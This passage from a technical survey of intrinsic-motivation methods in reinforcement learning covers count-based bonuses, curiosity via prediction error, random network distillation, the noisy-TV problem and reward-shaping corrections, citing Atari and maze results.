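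With a constant learning rate, the prediction gain never quite reaches zero. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent kept returning to one side of a room with torches that offered no points. The paper describes such lasting bonuses as useful milestones on the way to distant rooms, but a bonus based on true counts would shrink toward zero with repeated visits.

In *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Lobel, Bagaria and Konidaris (2023) checked the counts directly in a 42 × 42 grid that the agent saw only as images. PixelCNN gave the same bonus to cells visited once and cells visited 25 times. A correct bonus of 1/√N, where N is the number of visits, would have been five times larger for the cells visited once.

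### Counting short codes

A simpler approach is to turn each state into a short code and count the codes in an ordinary table. *#Exploration* (Tang, Houthooft and colleagues, 2016) does this with SimHash, which multiplies the state by a random matrix and keeps only the signs of the k results. The bonus is β divided by the square root of the number of times the code has come up.

SimHash treats two states as similar if the angle between them, as vectors, is small. Each bit of their hash codes differs with probability equal to the angle divided by 180°. Two screens 1° apart therefore share a 16-bit code about 91% of the time, but a 256-bit code only 24% of the time. At 10° apart, the probabilities are 40% and less than one in a million.

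The length of the code determines how coarsely the agent counts states. On the game Frostbite, the agent averaged 3,326 points with 16 bits, 4,683 with 256 and 1,117 with 512, less than the 2,869 it scored with no bonus. Tang and colleagues found that the longest codes captured trivial details, so every state looked new. But on Venture, 512 bits did best and 16 bits scored zero, so the best length depends on the game.

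Angles between raw pixels are also a poor guide to what matters in a game. On Montezuma's Revenge, an agent using SimHash scored 0 when it hashed raw pixels, 75 when it hashed codes from an autoencoder (a network trained to compress and rebuild the screen), and 238 when it hashed a coarse mosaic of the screen's colours. Pseudo-counts scored higher, and Tang and colleagues attributed this partly to their own learning algorithm, which did not reuse old experience.

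They then designed a code by hand from the game's memory, using the room number, the player's rough position and the state of the doors, key and barriers. Their best agent with this code reached 6,600 points, the same as the best pseudo-count run, but the code depended on knowledge that an agent normally lacks.

Adding enemy positions to the handmade code lowered the average score from 5,661 to 1,672, even though the player needs that information to survive. Each enemy movement now produced a new code, so the agent could collect bonuses by watching enemies from a distance instead of going to other rooms. Replacing the enemy positions with random numbers did less harm, giving a score of 3,112, probably because random numbers make all places look equally new and so give the agent no reason to stay near an enemy.

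### Counting by where a state leads

*Count-Based Exploration with the Successor Representation* (Machado, Bellemare and Bowling, 2018) uses the successor representation instead of a model of images. A state's successor representation lists how often the agent can expect to visit each state from there, with later visits discounted by γ. Two states have similar representations if they lead to the same places, even if they look different.

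The norm of the list is the sum of its entries. Because the agent is always in exactly one state, a fully learned list sums to 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ), for every state, so its norm doesn't indicate how novel a state is. But if the estimates start at zero, the norm rises towards this value as the agent learns, and it has usually risen further for states the agent has visited more. Machado and colleagues use one divided by the norm as the bonus, so the bonus works only while the representation is still being learned.

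They also prove a link to visit counts for a slightly altered version, in which each state has one imaginary transition that leads nowhere. The resulting bounds are loose: at γ = 0.95, the norm can lie between about 1.5 and 19.5 for a state visited once, and between about 1.95 and 20 for a state visited a million times. Both ranges include a norm of 5, for example, so the evidence for this bonus comes from experiments.

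The bonus raised the average total reward over 5,000 steps from about 25,000 to 1.2 million in RiverSwim, a six-state task where a small reward is easy to reach and a large one is hard to reach. For Atari, Machado and colleagues replaced the list of states with features from a neural network. After 100 million frames with sticky actions, which randomly repeat the agent's previous action, the agent averaged 1,395 points on Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 2,942 for CTS and 1,672 for PixelCNN. It averaged 104 on Private Eye, compared with 14,386 for PixelCNN.

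The method depends on the network learning useful features before any reward arrives, so the network was also trained to predict the next screen. The average score on Montezuma's Revenge fell to 100 without this extra task and was 399 with the task but no bonus, so the agent needed both.

### Counting with coin flips

Lobel and colleagues estimate counts without a density model. Each time the agent visits a state, their method flips a set of fair coins, records each result as +1 or −1, and trains a network to predict the results from the state. Since the flips are random, the network minimizes its error by outputting their average for that state. After n visits, each coin's average has an expected square of 1/n, which shrinks as n grows because the pluses and minuses cancel more fully. Squaring the network's outputs and averaging over the coins therefore estimates 1/n, and the exploration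 bonus is the square root of that estimate.

The network can train on random batches and revisit old data, which density-based counts do not allow. In the grid of 42 × 42 cells, its bonuses closely matched the real counts. How it generalises still depends on the network. Its output tends to be near zero for a state very unlike its training data, which would wrongly imply a high count. Lobel and colleagues correct this by adding the output of a fixed random network, scaled so that a new state starts with a count of about 1. On Montezuma's Revenge, the method performed only about as well as PixelCNN, despite its more accurate counts.

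Researchers have since applied these counts to language models, where differently worded texts can express the same idea. *CDE* (2025) uses hash codes, and *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025) uses coin flips. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues prove in *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (2026) that a UCB1 agent that counts m equivalent versions of each inferior action separately has m times the long-run regret of one that counts them together.

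## How does prediction error become curiosity?

An agent can also measure novelty without counting, by predicting what it will see. Predictions tend to be poor in unfamiliar situations and to improve with experience, so a large error is a sign of novelty. In 1991 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed using this error as a reward. The agent trains a world model, which predicts the next state from the current state and an action, and it earns a reward when the prediction is wrong. It therefore seeks out situations the model predicts badly, and the experience it gathers there improves the model. As the error falls, so does the reward, and the agent moves on. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, credits Schmidhuber with the first formal computational methods for artificial curiosity. Another of Schmidhuber's 1991 papers rewarded improvement in prediction instead, because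 some errors never go away.

### Predicting only what matters to the agent

Predicting a game screen pixel by pixel is hard, and much of the effort goes into details that make no difference. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, give the example of leaves moving in a breeze. No model can predict where each leaf will be, so an agent with a reward for pixel errors would stay curious about leaves forever. Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) predicts a list of 288 learned features instead of pixels. It has three parts:

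- An encoder turns the screens before and after an action into feature vectors, φ(s) and φ(s′).
- An inverse model receives both vectors and guesses which action the agent took. Its mistakes train the encoder, so the features come to contain whatever helps to identify the action.
- A forward model receives φ(s) and the action, and predicts φ(s′).

The intrinsic reward is the forward model's error,

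i = (η/2) ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

where φ̂(s′) is the prediction and η sets the scale. The positions of the leaves don't help the inverse model guess the action, so the encoder has no reason to include them. The inverse model also rules out a trivial solution. If the encoder only had to make the forward model's task easy, it could output the same vector for every screen, and the error would be zero everywhere.

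Pathak and colleagues wanted the features to cover what the agent controls and anything else that can affect it, such as another vehicle. But an approaching vehicle reveals little about which button the agent just pressed, so the features may leave it out.

"Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction" tested ICM in VizDoom, a research version of Doom, on a nine-room map where the only reward was +1 for finding a vest. When the agent started 270 steps from the vest by the shortest route, A3C alone never learned the task, while A3C with ICM learned it in every run. At 350 steps, ICM succeeded in two out of three runs, while A3C alone and a version of ICM that predicted pixels always failed. The pixel version had learned the task at 270 steps, but it struggled at that distance when white noise covered 40% of the screen, while ICM still succeeded. Replacing the curiosity reward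 with random numbers did not work, so the benefit came from what the reward measured.

Pathak and colleagues trained a curiosity-driven agent on Super Mario Bros. with no extrinsic reward. It crossed more than 30% of the first level and learned to kill or dodge enemies, probably because dying kept it from seeing new parts of the level. It got no further partly because of a pit 38% of the way through, which takes a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses to cross. The agent gets no curiosity reward from the far side until it has crossed.

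The curiosity reward could also fade as the agent learned. After training on Level 1, the agent covered an average distance of 319 on Level 3 without further training. With further training on Level 3, this fell to 98. The agent kept reaching a point it could not pass. Everything before that point became predictable, which left almost no reward to learn from, and its policy deteriorated.

### Playing without a score

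In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents with curiosity as the only reward in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. The agents predicted features of the next screen, and the study compared four kinds of features: raw pixels, the codes of an autoencoder, features from an inverse model as in ICM, and the outputs of a random network whose weights never change. Random features may lose important information, but they give the forward model a fixed target, whereas learned features shift during training.

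Pixels worked badly as features in every environment. Agents with inverse-model features scored higher than random play on 75% of the Atari games, and agents with random features did so on 70%. Inverse-model features beat random features on only 55% of the games. The study suggests that these games may be visually simpler than people thought. Learned features transferred better to new levels of Super Mario Bros. Training on Level 1-1 helped agents with either kind of features on Level 1-2, which looks similar, but it helped only those with learned features on Level 1-3, which has a different colour scheme.

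Random play is an easy baseline to beat, yet curious agents scored below it on some games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey. It is more surprising that they earned points at all, which Burda and colleagues attribute largely to the design of the games. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Each hit scores points and leaves a more complicated pattern of bricks, which is harder to predict. Losing the last life restores the original wall, which the agent has seen many times. An agent rewarded only for reaching unpredictable screens therefore has to keep the ball in play and hit bricks. Game designers typically place new scenery and challenges where a successful player will find them, so novelty and score rise together. This may not hold for tasks that weren't designed to be interesting.

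An end-of-episode signal can also make curiosity look more capable than it is. An agent that receives +1 for every step it stays alive can do well at Breakout without curiosity. Any positive intrinsic reward has a similar effect if the agent's future return becomes zero at death. The study therefore hid the end of the episode from the agents, so the only penalty for dying was being sent back to a familiar starting point.

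With these precautions, an agent trained on 2,048 parallel copies of Super Mario Bros. discovered 11 levels. Two curious Pong players became skilled enough to sustain rallies so long that the Atari emulator broke down, though neither was trying to win.

### Rewarding what the agent learns

Prediction error includes mistakes that no amount of data would correct, but information gain leaves these out. Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *VIME*, short for "variational information maximizing exploration", made it usable with neural networks. Their agent has a probability distribution over the weights θ of its world model and learns from

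r = e + η D_KL[ p(θ | history, a, s′) ‖ p(θ | history) ]

D_KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much the new belief differs from the old one and is zero if they are the same. For example, if an action tosses a coin that the agent already knows is fair, the agent still predicts half the tosses wrongly, but the tosses don't change its beliefs, so the bonus is zero.

Computing the exact belief is infeasible for a neural network, so VIME uses an approximation called a Bayesian neural network, which stores a mean and a standard deviation for every weight. If one observation moves a weight's mean by one standard deviation and leaves the standard deviation unchanged, that weight adds 1/2 to the divergence, while a move of a tenth of a standard deviation adds 1/200. The agent estimates the update for each transition separately and sums the contributions of all the weights.

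Houthooft and colleagues tested VIME on simulated robots and other control tasks with continuous actions, such as forces. A table of visit counts is impractical for such tasks. For one walking robot, states and actions together have 26 dimensions, so dividing each dimension into ten bins would require 10^26 entries. Three of the tasks had sparse rewards. In one, a simulated cheetah received no reward until it had moved forward five units. On these three tasks, agents that explored by adding random noise to their actions almost never reached the goal. A bonus for the Bayesian network's prediction error also performed poorly, whereas VIME reached the goal in most cases.

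Each state in these tasks is described by at most 33 numbers, and images are harder. On the 270-step VizDoom task, Pathak and colleagues list an average score of 46% for VIME and 100% for ICM. Another group obtained the VIME figure using a different learning algorithm, so the comparison is loose.

*Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) modifies information gain by subtracting a penalty for outcomes that remain random however much the agent learns. The agent explores while there is something to learn and afterwards prefers predictable outcomes. Information gain is hard to estimate, and a common substitute is the disagreement among several networks. In Furutanpey and Dustdar's system this disagreement had shrunk to about 10^−7, so they used a function of visit counts that fades as 1/N. They tested the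 method on two 10 × 10 grid worlds.

### Predicting a random network

Random network distillation (RND), which Burda and colleagues introduced later in 2018, drops the world model. The agent no longer predicts what will happen next. It has two networks that both look at the screen it has just reached. The target network f has random weights that never change, and its output is an arbitrary list of numbers. The predictor network f̂ trains on the agent's experience to reproduce that list. The bonus is the squared error:

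i = ‖f̂(s′) − f(s′)‖²

Although the target's output has no meaning in itself, the prediction error is high on unfamiliar screens because the predictor can match the target only on screens similar to those in its training data. The target always gives the same output for the same screen, so randomness does not add to the error. The predictor's architecture can also represent the target exactly, so its errors don't come from a lack of capacity.

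The predictor could in principle learn to copy the target on every possible screen, which would eliminate the bonus even in places the agent had never been. Burda and colleagues tested for this with images of handwritten digits. They trained a predictor on many zeros and a varying number of examples of another digit, then measured its error on new images of that other digit. The error fell steadily as the number of examples rose, so the predictor had not learned to copy the target on every image.

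RND needs to normalise both its intrinsic rewards and its observations. Prediction errors vary in size between games and during training, so the agent divides the intrinsic reward by a running estimate of the standard deviation of the intrinsic returns. It also shifts and scales each pixel to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then clips the result to between −5 and 5. Without this pixel normalisation, the target network's output might hardly differ from one screen to another, because the network can't adapt to the brightness of a particular game.

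"Game over" also affects the two kinds of reward differently. In ordinary training, the return stops at the end of the episode, so an agent that dies loses all its future reward. Burda and colleagues argue that this makes a curious agent too cautious. Their example is a player who attempts a dangerous jump to reach what may be a secret room. If the player dies, the room is still there in the next game, and the real penalty is having to replay the familiar beginning. They therefore let the intrinsic return continue across episodes. The extrinsic return still stops, since otherwise an agent could collect an easy reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat this forever.

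The value network has two outputs, or heads. V_E predicts the extrinsic return, and V_I predicts the intrinsic return. Returns are sums of rewards, so the total value is V_E + V_I. The heads can also use different discount factors, typically 0.999 for extrinsic reward and 0.99 for intrinsic reward. At 0.999, a reward 300 steps away keeps 74% of its value.

### What RND achieved, and why

Without extrinsic reward, RND agents consistently found more than half of the 24 rooms on the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, and one run found 21. That run's intrinsic return included rewards from after "game over", which led to more exploration than ending the return there. With both intrinsic and extrinsic rewards, the best agent often found 22 rooms and occasionally finished the level.

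Burda and colleagues compared RND with two alternatives. One was the underlying learning algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimization), without a bonus. The other was a bonus for errors in predicting random features of the next screen from the current screen and action, with the rest of the method unchanged. These are the average scores at the end of training, with sticky actions:

| Game | RND | PPO, no bonus | Next-screen prediction | Average human |
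|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitar | 3,906 | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,351 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 8,152 | 2,497 | 400 | 4,753 |
| Pitfall | −3 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |
| Private Eye | 8,666 | 105 | 33 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 3,282 | 3,387 | 3,246 | 12,327 |
| Venture | 1,859 | 0 | 1,712 | 1,188 |

RND made a large difference on three of the six games. On Montezuma's Revenge, it was the first method to beat the average human without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. Next-screen prediction did badly there because sticky actions made it impossible to predict whether a step near a doorway would take the agent into the next room. The agent was rewarded for the resulting prediction errors, so it went back and forth between two rooms, a case of the noisy-TV problem.

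The scores also reflect a large amount of experience. Most runs used 128 copies of the game and 1.97 billion frames, about a year of play at 60 frames per second. Bellemare and colleagues had reached 3,439 points on Montezuma's Revenge with a twentieth as many frames. PPO reached 2,497 without a bonus, so scale explains part of the progress. With 1,024 copies and a policy network with memory, RND averaged 10,070. Another run, with only 32 copies but more training time, visited all 24 rooms and passed the first level once, with a best score of 17,500.

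Other experiments changed one design choice at a time. Letting the intrinsic return continue after death increased the number of rooms the agent found but hardly changed its average score. Two value heads were no better than one when both returns stopped at death, so their advantage is allowing the returns to differ. Raising the extrinsic discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999 greatly improved the score, but also raising the intrinsic discount factor lowered the score.

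Burda and colleagues concluded that RND handles local exploration, such as whether to touch an object, but not plans that span a whole level. The first level of Montezuma's Revenge has six doors and only four keys, each of which works once, and the last room lies behind two doors. To reach it, the agent has to leave some easy doors closed, even though opening them earns an immediate reward. The bonus for saving keys was too small to make up for that lost reward, so the agent rarely discovered this strategy.

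### Better targets

A random target's features may be insensitive to differences that matter. *BYOL-Explore* (Guo, Thakoor and colleagues, 2022) instead trains the target together with the world model. An encoder turns each screen into features, and a network with memory summarises the history. The model uses that summary and the agent's next actions to predict the features of future screens, up to eight steps ahead in Atari games. The target features come from a copy of the encoder whose weights move 1% of the way towards the current encoder's weights after each training step. The same prediction error trains the encoder and the world model and serves as the intrinsic reward.

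At first the target copy is random, so the model predicts random features, much as in RND. To predict them well, the encoder has to pick up information that helps predict the future. As this information gradually passes into the target copy, the targets become more meaningful. Freezing the target removed nearly all the benefit. BYOL-Explore beat the average human on eight of ten hard Atari games, while the frozen version did so on none. On Montezuma's Revenge, BYOL-Explore's best average score during training was 13,518, and the frozen version's was 9.

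Guo and colleagues also ran RND and ICM with their own learning algorithm, and the two methods scored 4,554 and 300 respectively on the same game. On Pitfall, BYOL-Explore scored 25,176, while RND, ICM and the agent with no bonus all stayed at 0. BYOL-Explore explored more than 20 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge on average with intrinsic reward alone, although its intrinsic return stopped at "game over".

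The gap was wider on DM-HARD-8, a set of eight 3-D tasks in which the agent has a first-person view and must use objects in the right order to reach an apple. BYOL-Explore did well on five of the eight. RND and ICM scored nothing on most of them, though RND achieved the maximum score on the one task that mainly required moving around. Guo and colleagues suggest that predicting random features encourages an agent to visit new places, but not to pick things up and use them. They describe the dynamics of all these environments as fairly deterministic, so the results don't show how the method performs when there is a lot of randomness.

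Another way to improve RND is to train its target network separately from the predictor. Pecháč, Chovanec and Farkaš (2023), in *Self-supervised network distillation*, found that RND's random features differ between rooms of Montezuma's Revenge but barely vary within a room. The bonus also faded towards zero as the predictor learned to match the target. They tried three training rules for the target. One pushes the features of different screens apart, and the other two make the features of consecutive screens similar while keeping features varied overall. The predictor then has to match a changing and more detailed target, so the bonus persists.

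The best of these variants reached an average maximum score of 14,973 on Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 6,689 for RND, but Pecháč and colleagues had tuned their settings on that game. The same variant did much worse than RND on Gravitar (2,469 against 5,600) and Private Eye (4,438 against 14,996). No variant was best on every game, and all of them scored 0 on Pitfall. A bonus that never fades also lacks a property that the theory of exploration requires.

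Work from 2026 changes what the predictor has to learn. In *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, the targets are several random value functions, and the bonus is the largest prediction error among them. A value function depends on what happens later, so the error for an action includes the discounted error at the next state, and the bonus reflects how the environment works as well as how unfamiliar the current state is. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* interprets RND as a simple form of optimism, in which the value function adds up the novelty the agent can expect to find later. Its algorithm, DEVOTE, replaces the single random target with a distribution of them and adds a penalty that keeps the networks able to learn as the bonus changes, and both changes mattered in its experiments.

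The original version of RND is still in use, and *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) applies it to language models that learn to solve math problems.

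## How do intrinsic rewards go wrong?

In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent walked back and forth between two rooms because sticky actions kept its prediction error high there. It was correctly maximising its intrinsic reward. Burda and colleagues saw similar behaviour on Private Eye and Pitfall. These failures, like others, occur because what an intrinsic reward measures differs from what would help the agent learn the task.

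### The noisy TV

In a thought experiment called the noisy-TV problem, the environment contains a television that jumps to a random channel whenever the agent presses a button. If the agent's reward is its prediction error, the television keeps producing reward after everything else has become familiar. Burda and colleagues quantified this in their large-scale study of curiosity. If the reward is −log p, where p is the probability that the agent's model gave to what happened next, then even an agent with a perfect model receives an average reward equal to the entropy of the transition. That is 1 bit for a coin toss and 6 bits for a jump to one of 64 equally likely channels. With γ = 0.99, receiving 6 bits per step forever gives a discounted return of 600 bits, so the agent should leave the television only for a higher return.

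Burda and colleagues had not noticed this effect in the games they studied, so they tested for it in a 3-D maze of nine rooms, with a single reward of +1 in the room farthest from the start. PPO without curiosity never found the goal, while agents with curiosity typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television and an action that changed the channel. This slowed learning drastically, though some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently after long training.

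ICM's features did not protect the agent, even though they are meant to leave out whatever doesn't help identify its actions. A new picture on the screen is good evidence that the agent has just pressed the button, so including the picture in the features helps the inverse model identify that action.

### Which errors RND removes

The paper that introduced RND lists four sources of prediction error:

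- The network has seen too few similar examples. This is epistemic uncertainty.
- The thing it has to predict is random. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which remains however much data the agent collects.
- The model is too simple to represent the right answer, or lacks information that it needs.
- Training fails to find the best predictor that the model could represent.

"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" lists four sources of prediction error: too little training data from similar states, randomness in the target, a predictor that lacks the information or capacity to fit the target, and optimization that fails to find a good fit. Only the error from too little data is useful for exploration. RND's predictor learns to match the output of a fixed, randomly initialized network, which removes the errors from randomness and from an inadequate predictor, but the optimization error remains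 alongside the useful one. If gradient descent has trouble fitting the target on certain screens, the bonus there stays high no matter how often the agent visits.

A random screen can still distract an RND agent. The bonus for watching a television with thirty fixed pictures would eventually fade as the predictor learned them, but every frame of white noise is a new input, so the prediction error may stay high. *URLB* (2021), a benchmark for learning without task rewards, lists the noisy TV as a problem for RND too.

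*Beyond Surprise* (Le, Do et al., 2023) tested this in a maze where the agent carried the television. The task was to find a red box, and one of the agent's four actions replaced its view with fresh white noise. PPO without a bonus averaged a return of about 0.85, and RND did worse. Le and colleagues propose rewarding the novelty of an error instead of its size. An autoencoder learns to reconstruct RND's error vectors, and its reconstruction error is the bonus, so errors of a familiar kind earn little reward. Adding the autoencoder raised RND's return by around 25%, to 0.9. This was the only bonus tested that beat PPO without one, and the margin was small.

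Attraction to noise doesn't always hurt an agent's performance much. In a grid world from *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), an RND agent spent roughly two to four times as long in the television room as a goal-conditioned agent, which receives its goal as an input. The television lowered RND's success rate by only about 11%, compared with 8% for the goal-conditioned agent. RND covered 91% of the states and the goal-conditioned agent 36%, but many states differed only in what the television showed, so counting visited states can overstate how well an agent drawn to the television explores.

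### Rewards that ignore noise

One remedy is to reward learning progress, the fall in prediction error, instead of the error itself. The error on static stays just as large after training, so the agent gets no reward for watching it. Schmidhuber proposed this in 1991, and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, Frédéric Kaplan and Verena Hafner developed it further in 2007. Burda and colleagues thought such methods needed too much computation to scale, since measuring progress means comparing a model before and after it learns.

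Rewarding learning progress can also work less well than rewarding plain surprise, even where noise is not a problem. *Surprise-Based Intrinsic Motivation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) compared the two. On Freeway, the agent found some reward in 6 of 10 runs with no bonus, 8 of 10 with learning progress, and all 10 with surprise. With so few runs, the difference between 8 and 10 could be chance. Surprise also did best on Venture.

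Another remedy is ensemble disagreement, which *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta, 2019) tested on Atari games with added randomness, simulated control tasks and a real robot. The agent trains several models of the environment and earns a reward when their predictions differ. For a fair coin that lands on 0 or 1, the best prediction is 0.5, which leaves a squared error of 0.25 on every toss. But if each model has learned from its own 100 tosses, their predictions vary around 0.5 with a variance of only 0.25/100, or 0.0025. This variance keeps shrinking as the models see more tosses, while the error remains. Because disagreement depends only on the models' predictions and not on what actually happens next, the agent can also improve its policy by differentiating through the models, without reinforcement learning.

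An agent can also estimate the noise and subtract it. In *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), the aleatoric mapping agent (AMA) uses a network to predict the next observation and its variance. The reward is the squared error minus a multiple of the predicted variance. For the coin, this is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 once the network has learned the variance. The paper tested AMA in small grid worlds where one action filled about half of the next observation with random numbers. An agent with a plain prediction-error reward visited far fewer states because of this noise, but AMA was hardly affected.

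*Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration without Harm from Observational Noise* (2024) found that maze blocks that took on random colours at every step could harm curiosity about observations, while curiosity about the hidden state of the agent's model was more resilient.

### Learning progress monitoring

All these methods need data before they can tell noise from novelty, and until then the agent may waste its time on noise. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, tried to shorten this phase with a new version of learning progress called learning progress monitoring (LPM). One network predicts the next observation. A second, the error model, predicts how large the first network's error would have been before its latest update. The intrinsic reward is

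i = expected log error before the update − log error now

An update that halves the error gives a reward of ln 2, or about 0.69, regardless of the error's initial size. For white noise, the two terms are equal on average, so the reward is about zero.

Hou and colleagues prove that a comparison with one particular earlier model can give a negative reward even when the agent has learned something. This is a drawback of using a saved copy of the old network, though that would seem simpler than using an error model. They also prove that a reward using the expected error is at least a constant times the information gain, and that each is zero exactly when the other is. This proof assumes Gaussian noise and replaces the exact likelihood with an approximation. The lower bound alone does not rule out a larger reward for a smaller gain, although they describe the reward as rising with information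 gain.

The simplest test used images of handwritten digits. A 0 was always followed by the same 0, while a 1 was followed by a random image of a digit from 2 to 9. LPM's reward for both transitions reached zero after about 150 steps. AMA's rewards took about 400 steps to reach zero and were higher for the random transition until then. EDT, which rewards an observation for being unlike earlier ones in the episode, always gave the random transition a higher reward.

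The next test was a 3-D maze with 2,176 states and no task reward. In one version, a wall showed random pixels. In another, the agent's view changed to a random photograph when it stood idle. LPM visited 1,434 states with the noisy wall and 1,340 with the photographs, more than any other method in both cases. Without noise, EDT led with 1,276 states, though LPM's overall average implies LPM was only about 7 behind.

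Hou and colleagues also used Mountain Car, a task in which a car has to build up speed to climb a hill. They removed the usual reward and divided the possible positions and speeds into 100 bins. In the noisy version, an extra control could freeze the car and return random observations. These are the shares of bins that some of the methods visited, averaged over five runs:

| Method | Without noise | With noise | Relative drop |
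|---|---|---|---|
| LPM | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| AMA | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60.0% |
| Prediction error with inverse-model features | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |

Noise reduced LPM's exploration the least, but without noise, four of the six other methods explored more than LPM did. LPM's lead over ensemble disagreement in the noisy version is also uncertain, because LPM's results had a standard deviation of 14.6 percentage points.

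On Atari games with similar photographs, LPM scored best in four of six comparisons, and noise reduced its Space Invaders score by 3.9%. The method that scored highest on the ordinary version of that game lost its entire score when noise was added. On Montezuma's Revenge, LPM began earning meaningful reward within 20 million steps, compared with 50 million for RND.

### Bonuses that fade too soon

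A bonus that fades is safe from the noisy TV, but it may fade before the policy has learned from it. RND's bonus shrinks as the predictor trains, regardless of what the policy has learned. Running more copies of the game makes this worse. With 1,024 copies, the agent collects 32 times as much data per policy update as with 32 copies, and a predictor trained on all of it would shrink the bonus much sooner. Burda and colleagues therefore trained the predictor on only as much data per update as 32 copies would produce. With that correction, agents with more copies scored higher after a similar number of updates.

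A bonus can last long enough to teach a behaviour but not to preserve it. Burda and colleagues trained RND agents on Montezuma's Revenge without task reward, and four of five runs in the best setting reached a top score of 6,700 points. The agents did not keep scoring that well, because picking up keys and opening doors stopped earning a bonus once these actions were familiar. A task reward can preserve such behaviour. Stanley and Clune call a related failure detachment, in which the agent uses up the bonuses on the way to an unexplored area and then has no reason to return there.

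### Distraction and danger

On tasks with frequent rewards, a bonus may only distract the agent. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) describes a map with task rewards along the top and an empty corridor along the bottom. Every location is novel at the start, so an agent can collect a large total bonus by walking down the corridor, and may learn to do that instead of the task. On the Atari game James Bond, PPO without a bonus did substantially better than RND, the reverse of the result on Montezuma's Revenge. *Mixture of Autoencoder Experts Guidance using Unlabeled and Incomplete Data* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2025) reports that RND and ICM also performed poorly on simulated robots with dense rewards.

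A smaller β would help on James Bond and hurt on Montezuma's Revenge, and the best value can change during training. Malomgré and Simoens give a bonus for states that resemble an expert's and decay its weight exponentially on a fixed schedule. This requires guessing in advance how long exploration will take.

Chen and colleagues adjust the balance automatically. Their method, EIPO (extrinsic-intrinsic policy optimization), trains one policy on the task reward alone and another on

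r = (1 + α)e + i

The exploring policy should earn as much task reward as the best possible policy. That maximum is unknown, so EIPO uses the task reward of the other policy as a stand-in. EIPO raises α when the exploring policy earns less than the other, which gives the task reward more weight relative to the bonus, and lowers α when it earns more. At α = 9, the task reward has ten times its weight at α = 0. EIPO matched the better of PPO and RND on both James Bond and Montezuma's Revenge, and Chen and colleagues report consistent gains across 61 Atari games.

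A novelty bonus can also draw an agent toward danger. Once an RND agent had collected all the rewards it could reliably get in Montezuma's Revenge, it often began jumping back and forth over a moving skull, passing between laser gates, and stepping on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues call this "dancing with skulls". They suggest that dangerous states keep their bonus because they are hard to reach and survive in, and so stay rare in the agent's experience. In one recorded episode, many of the spikes in the bonus came when the agent lost a life or narrowly escaped an enemy. RND's intrinsic return also continues after "game over", so the agent loses little future bonus by dying.

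### Bonuses that change the best policy

Even perfect training would not help if the bonus changes which policy is optimal. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a kind of extra reward that never does this. The designer gives each state a number Φ, called its potential, and adds

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

at every step. When the agent sums these rewards over an episode with discounting, all the intermediate potentials cancel. If the final state has potential 0, only −Φ of the starting state is left. The agent's actions have no influence on that number, so the extra reward changes the return of every policy by the same amount. Entering a state with high potential earns a reward, but leaving it again costs as much.

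Novelty bonuses have no such correction. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that without one, they can make novelty more valuable than finishing the task. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) supplies a correction for any intrinsic reward. The agent receives its bonuses during the episode, and the method subtracts them all at the last step. Because later rewards count for less, the amount subtracted has to be larger than the bonus. At γ = 0.99, offsetting a bonus of 1 requires subtracting about 2.7 after 99 steps, or about 23,000 after 1,000 steps. A more general version subtracts each bonus after a fixed delay, and another method, PIES (policy-invariant explicit shaping), shrinks the bonus to zero before training ends.

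Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, tried all three on Montezuma's Revenge, and none outperformed uncorrected RND. They argue that repayment is too restrictive because it makes the total intrinsic return independent of the agent's actions. Their method, ADOPS, did outperform RND. ADOPS changes a bonus only if it would make a worse action look best or a best action look worse. The guarantee applies to an ideal version that knows the optimal values, but a real agent has only its networks' estimates of them.

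Preserving the optimal policy may also be the wrong standard while the agent is still learning, because the optimal policy for an agent that knows the whole task never explores. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* describes a 2025 alternative that assigns potentials to states of knowledge and gives conditions for preserving the best policy for an agent that starts out uncertain. Another option is a bonus that fades to zero, which Caron and colleagues recommend because a persistent bonus can keep the trained policy away from the optimum.

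### The alarm and the display

Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) show in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* that maximising an intrinsic reward often doesn't lead the agent to gather the most useful information. Removing noise and preserving the optimal policy don't guarantee that it will.

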